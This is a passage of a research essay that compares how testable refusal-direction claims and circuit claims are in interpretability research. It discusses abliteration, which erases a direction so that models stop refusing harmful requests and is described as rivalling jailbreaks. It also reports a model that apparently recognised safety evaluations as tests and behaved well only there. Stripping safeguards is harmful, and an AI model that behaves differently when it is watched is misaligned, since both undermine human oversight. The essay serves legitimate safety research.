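$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\text{average performance with the component removed}}{\text{average performance of the intact model}}.$$

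If "performance" means the refusal rate on harmful requests, Leung's Qwen model scores 1, because it went from refusing everything to refusing nothing.

The sufficiency score compares the intact model with one in which the experimenter has replaced everything outside the component. This is the harder test and the usual one for circuits. For the indirect-object circuit, the experimenter must replace 98.9 per cent of the model's combinations of attention head and token position, and the score depends on what replaces them. Erasing a direction, by contrast, changes one dimension out of thousands and leaves the rest of the model running as usual.

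Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to an otherwise intact model, which is a much easier test to pass than the sufficiency test in this form. The direction could not pass the sufficiency test because a model reduced to one direction could not write a sentence.

A claim that is easy to check can still be false. Claims about steering vectors for corrigibility or for immediate reward also specify a change to the model and predict its effect. Tan and colleagues tested these predictions on individual inputs and found that steering had the opposite effect on many of them.

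### The size of the effect

With 100 prompts, the standard error of a refusal rate is at most 5 percentage points, so a fall of 80 points is not due to chance. A large effect is also clear even when the judge makes some errors. If the judge mislabels 10 per cent of refusals and 10 per cent of other answers, a true fall from 95 to 15 per cent appears as a fall from 86 to 22 per cent. A true fall of 3 points would appear as 2.4 points, too small to distinguish from sampling error.

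This protection fails if the intervention changes how often the judge makes mistakes. *CircuitSteer* (2026) still scores refusal by keyword and describes this as standard practice. In the reasoning model Yang and colleagues studied, matching typical phrases caught only 36 per cent of refusals. If an intervention moved another model from stock refusals to refusals like that model's, phrase matching would record a fall of 64 points even though the model still refused everything. Arditi and colleagues' 2024 result is safer because they also used a classifier that checks whether the answer does what the user asked.

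Circuits can also have large effects. When Geng and colleagues replaced half of the indirect-object circuit's connections with random ones, the circuit agreed with the full model far less often, so few people doubt that those connections matter. People disagree about how completely the connections explain the behaviour and whether a different set would explain it equally well, and a larger effect would not settle either question.

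### One working direction is enough

As a claim of existence, the 2024 result needed only one working direction in each model.

A claim that a circuit is complete covers far more cases than a claim about a direction. The indirect-object circuit has 26 heads. If it is complete, it should match the full model whichever of these heads an experimenter removes from both. There are $2^{26}$, or about 67 million, sets of heads to remove, and a mismatch on any one of them refutes the claim. Wang, Variengien and colleagues, who proposed the circuit, found some mismatches themselves.

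A failed search does not refute a claim that a direction exists. In a comparison of seven small models published on a personal website, erasing the best direction found in Llama 3.2 3B produced only 15 per cent compliance. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering*, found a vector that steered refusal in the same model. They searched several token positions as well as layers, and their best vector came from the fourth token from the end of the prompt. They subtracted the vector instead of erasing its direction, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but the earlier search probably missed an effective direction.

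Nobody could check the claim that some direction exists if every failure to find one could be blamed on the search. A published procedure solves much of this problem, because people can test whether it finds a direction in a particular model. Leung also decided in advance how far refusals had to fall to support the claim, so the experiment could have produced evidence against it.

The stronger claim that refusal depends on one direction and no other has fared badly.

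### Different analysts, different choices

Different methods of building a refusal direction often produce one that works. Wang and colleagues, who counted how many directions it takes to control refusal, compared three methods. One sorts the differences between harmful and harmless prompts into clusters, and with a single cluster it gives the ordinary difference-in-means. Another, principal component analysis, discards the average difference, which the difference-in-means keeps, and uses the variation around it. All three methods gave good control in Qwen 2.5 3B. Cheng and colleagues compared the difference-in-means with two vectors they trained on example answers. The cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but all three steered refusal.

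The choice of layer matters much more, and moving by a single layer can make ablation fail. But a bad choice is easy to notice because the model keeps refusing, and the researcher can try another layer and judge it by the same standard.

People who search for circuits get a less clear warning that something is wrong, because they also choose how to measure success. Mahale proposed that an explanation is stable enough to file with a regulator only if at least 80 per cent of reasonable analyses lead to the same statement, or 90 or 95 per cent under stricter versions of the rule. For the indirect-object task, only 41 per cent of analyses led to the most common statement. Even for a statement with only two possible forms, written for people affected by an automated decision, the figure was just 72.9 per cent.

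It is also hard to guess which choice to standardise. The combination of replacement method and the altered prompts that supplied the replacements accounted for 78.8 per cent of the variation in circuit size. Yet if every analyst had used the same replacement method, the chance that two of them disagreed would have fallen only from 73.2 to 70.1 per cent.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to circuits. Whether a model refuses is a yes-or-no question, while Mahale's main analysis produced nine different statements. The evidence about circuits is also fairly consistent on an equally simple question, such as whether the chosen components matter more than random ones. And none of the refusal studies tested nearly as many combinations of choices as Mahale's 15,840.

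### Cost and demand

The refusal experiment takes little money or expertise. The forum post *single direction vs low rank refusal in small llms* describes a reproduction in Qwen 1.8B that started from a public notebook. Leung, who wrote the post, was new to interpretability but found the notebook fairly straightforward to use.

Labour explains better than computing power why circuits were harder to check. Sharkey and colleagues think researchers have often failed to validate their hypotheses properly because doing so takes so much time and mental effort. An explanation with seven classes of attention head includes at least seven claims about what heads do, and each needs its own experiment. Wang, Variengien and colleagues ran out of time for some of their experiments. Computing power does not explain the difficulty, because GPT-2 small is much smaller than any of the thirteen refusal models,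 and Mahale tested thousands of combinations on it alone.

Automation may reduce this labour. *Mechanist* (2026) describes an AI system that designs and runs interpretability experiments. To test it, the researchers gave it the claim from each of 16 recent papers, without the paper or its code. Human and AI judges rated its experiments as more reliable than those of two other AI systems, using criteria such as whether the system kept training and test data separate and chose a suitable method. These ratings measure how well a system can check a claim, not how many of the 16 claims were true.

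Many people also wanted to remove refusals for practical reasons, and they published thousands of abliterated models. Each one is weak evidence, because people seldom upload failures and few of the models come with a controlled test. Researchers who work on defences against abliteration provide better evidence. They have to abliterate an undefended model to show that their defence works, so each of their papers includes a replication as a by-product.

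Demand leads to more checks but doesn't determine their results. People also wanted more truthful models, but DoLa, a method for making answers more factual, failed in most of the models that Da Silva and colleagues tried.

### Whether refusal is a fair example

Refusal is the best-known success of steering, so any comparison that starts with it favours directions. A fairer comparison would draw claims at random from both kinds of research. Directions would then look much worse, since steering vectors for other traits moved about a third of inputs the wrong way in one large test. The indirect-object circuit is not a random example either. Researchers chose that task partly because it is simple, and the circuits for completing Python documentation and predicting later years did worse in some tests.

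Comparing a direction and a circuit for the same behaviour avoids part of this selection problem. Arditi and Obeso looked for a circuit behind refusal before they turned to directions, so their choice of refusal did not depend on knowing that a direction controlled it. The direction still carried over to other models better than the attention heads did. This is only one behaviour, but it suggests that selection does not entirely explain the contrast.

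The failures of other steering vectors are evidence that directions are not generally reliable. They are much weaker evidence that directions are hard to check, because researchers found these failures with the same kind of test that confirmed the refusal direction.

Refusal is also easy to score, because a person can usually recognise even an unusually worded refusal at a glance. Deception is much harder to score, as Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He compares testing a model for deceit by talking to it with asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but they are unreliable.

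People don't disagree about most refusals, but they can disagree about whether an answer is honest. Andy Zou's talk *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability* defines a truthful answer as one that matches the facts and an honest answer as one that matches what the model believes. In one example, a model was asked what it would tell the police after killing someone. It replied that it had been at home, and the detector flagged a lie. After the researchers strengthened the honesty direction, the model said that it was a lawyer and would not say anything. Zou counts this as technically not lying, but another judge could call it evasive or object that the model invented the claim to be a lawyer.

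### Claims about meaning

Measuring a model's honesty directly requires knowing what it believes. Zou infers this from the model's activations, using a direction that he takes to represent truth. When the model's answer on TruthfulQA contradicts the inferred belief, he concludes that the model is lying. But the model may have several conflicting representations, or the direction may track something close to truth, such as what a careful writer would say. Strengthening the direction makes answers more accurate, which is good evidence that it can be used to control them, but this result fits all three interpretations.

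In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, describes a more practical case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers computed the difference between the model's activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", then subtracted it from the model's activations. The model seemed to stop treating the evaluations as tests, so they became useful again.

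If a model misbehaves more after steering, the vector may have removed its suspicion or weakened its restraint. The number of bad answers would be the same either way, so to tell the two apart, researchers would need comparison vectors of the same size and prompts that separate suspicion from restraint.

Zhao and colleagues had the same problem with harm and refusal, and even their specially chosen prompts did not fully solve it. Finding out what a direction means takes much the same work as finding out what an attention head does.

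### Circuits that predict an intervention

Some claims about circuits are easy to check. Cheng and colleagues traced how a refusal vector affects later layers in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They estimated how much of the difference between the steered and unsteered model each connection accounted for. Then they steered the model while holding every connection outside a candidate circuit at its unsteered value. Circuits with 8 to 11 per cent of the connections recovered about 85 per cent of the steering effect, while the other connections alone recovered almost none.

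In Gemma and Llama, the circuits for the difference-in-means vector also overlapped with those for the two trained vectors, with typically at least 90 per cent of the smaller circuit lying inside the larger one. A circuit found with one vector also worked for the others, whereas random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10 per cent of the effect.

Cheng and colleagues measured overlap differently from Mahale, whose finding that most circuits barely overlapped looks like the opposite of theirs. When a small circuit lies inside a much larger one, the overlap is complete by Cheng's measure and almost zero by Mahale's. Cheng and colleagues also used one search method throughout, so their figures mostly reflect how similar the vectors' effects are and are weaker evidence of whether other analysts would find the same circuits.

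Cheng and colleagues' best evidence is a prediction they tested. An attention head's "queries" and "keys" determine which tokens it attends to, and its "values" determine what it copies from them. Almost none of the most important connections led to queries or keys, so steering should still work if every head attends to the same tokens as it does without steering. When they froze all attention scores at their unsteered levels, steering lost only 8.83 per cent of its performance.

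Anyone with the weights can repeat that test almost as easily as they can erase the refusal direction. Anthropic's incomplete graph of the "B O M B" refusal also led to a prediction that ordinary users of Claude could test. But both explanations are limited. Cheng's circuits begin where the vector enters the model, so they leave out how the model detects a harmful request. The circuit in Gemma is a list of about 900 connections, with no explanation of what each one does.

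### Top-down, mechanistic and pragmatic research

These results bear on a long-running dispute about which kind of interpretability deserves more effort. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue for top-down interpretability. They compare neural networks to the weather, a complex system that meteorologists predict without following every molecule. They doubt that anyone could reduce a model's weights, which can take up terabytes, to an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. If someone could, they suggest, a far simpler model would probably do the same job. They add that a short explanation leaves out rare cases, where the risks often lie.

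Critics also point to the past results of interpretability research. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers randomised some of a network's layers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to different kinds of sentence in different datasets. A study of the language model Chinchilla took months and explained only part of one narrow skill. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

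The work on refusal supports part of this argument, since researchers learned to control the behaviour without understanding the components behind it. But the point about rare cases applies at least as much to directions, because a single direction is an even shorter summary than a circuit and many steering vectors fail on particular inputs. Hendrycks is also not a neutral judge, as he co-wrote *Representation Engineering*.

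Zou's talk compares top-down interpretability to the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature without tracking individual particles. Physicists trust that law partly because statistical mechanics explains why the details average out and when they do not. Nobody has a comparable theory of which behaviours have a working direction, so researchers have to test each behaviour, and the results have been uneven.

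Amodei defends mechanistic work mainly as a way to find problems that do not show in a model's behaviour. His long-term aim is a kind of brain scan that could reveal a tendency to deceive or seek power. In 2025 he expected such a scan within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed incompleteness and difficulty with scaling among the field's open problems, so the goal looks distant.

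One example is a circuit that answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which help activate "Austin". A commenter in the forum discussion *SAE vs. RepE* found it odd that Anthropic's researchers had multiplied the China features by 8 and the Texas features by −2 to replace Texas with China. If the Texas features carried only the idea of Texas, multiplying them by zero should have been enough. The intervention worked, but the strength it needed suggests that the features are not as cleanly separated as the description implies.

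Amodei also cites an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others tried to find it. Some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools, which shows that the tools can help, but not whether those teams would have succeeded without them. *On optimism for interpretability*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, also argues for looking inside models, because scheming and sycophancy are hard to monitor from outside and comparing a model's internals before and after training could reveal changes nobody thought to look for.

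The strongest argument for bottom-up work is that it can discover the unexpected, and Nanda partly accepts this. His team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found them useful for suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but worse than steering vectors and probes at detecting or changing a concept the researchers already had in mind. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he calls probes a "really boring technique" that works, and favours using a portfolio of methods.

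Nanda's team has therefore given up on reverse-engineering whole models. It now picks a practical problem that matters for the safety of future systems, finds a similar task that can be measured on current models, and uses whatever method works. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but they aim to check after about two weeks whether they have found anything that improves an objective result, because Nanda thinks researchers easily fool themselves without such a check.

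The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to judging interpretability by whether a chosen metric improves. Work on refusal supports both Nanda's approach and this objection. Counting refusals quickly identified directions that worked, but it could not show whether they represented harm, refusal or something else. Researchers can improve a metric for years by gaining control over models without learning more about how they work. Still, a researcher who wants to understand a model can also choose a prediction as the measurable result, as Cheng and colleagues did with attention scores.

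Sharkey and colleagues are less concerned with the choice between top-down and bottom-up work than with how researchers validate either. They complain that researchers have too often treated hypotheses as conclusions. Their basic test is whether a hypothesis makes good predictions about the network's behaviour. They list several ways to apply it:

- predict what will happen when someone removes or activates a component;
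- predict unusual failures;
- build a replacement part by hand and see whether the network still works;
- try the method on a toy network whose workings are known;
- use the explanation to achieve a practical goal, preferably better than other methods can.

The refusal direction is useful in practice, since removing it rivals other jailbreaks in some models. Researchers once replaced the curve detectors in an image-recognition network with simple handmade versions. The refusal direction does not help them do the same for refusal, because they would need to know how the model detects harm.

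Peer review has not been enough to settle disputes about mechanisms. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study found both partly right, but their methods had prevented a direct comparison. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for replications, negative results and criticism that do not fit into a paper. Much of the early checking of claims about refusal appeared in this kind of informal writing, where failed or inconclusive attempts are easy to miss.

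*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict behaviour. None meets all three standards, and probing clearly meets only reproducibility. The paper does not rate steering or circuits, but by the same standards, the basic refusal claim does well on falsifiability and reproducibility. Its predictions are less dependable because nobody can yet tell in advance which models will be exceptions.

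### Four kinds of claim

Barez and colleagues recommend testing every interpretability claim for accuracy in assigning causes, completeness, stability, causal validity and usefulness to people, but they acknowledge that this could take too many resources in large studies. An easier first step is to decide what kind of claim a paper makes, because evidence for one kind often does little to support another. The table separates claims about control, meaning, mechanism and completeness. Claims of completeness have failed for both directions and circuits.

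| Kind of claim | Example | What would test it | How it has fared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Erasing this direction stops this model from refusing harmful requests | Erase it, compare the result with random directions, and check that the answers make sense | Confirmed in most chat models tested, with exceptions such as Llama 2 with its system prompt; less consistent in reasoning models; very uneven for other behaviours |
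| Meaning | This direction represents refusal and not harm | Use prompts in which refusal and harm come apart, and predict the effect on new questions | Partly supported in three small models; the answer may depend on the token from which the direction comes |
| Mechanism | Some heads detect the repeated name, and others output the remaining one | Intervene on each step, predict the effect on the next, and predict new errors | The procedure for indirect objects holds up fairly well in small models, but the list of heads varies; no list of heads for refusal works across models |
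| Completeness | These heads, or this direction, account for the whole behaviour | Remove them and see what still works, and search for alternatives | Failed for the indirect-object circuit, which can differ greatly from the model when certain heads are missing; failed for refusal, which other directions can also control |
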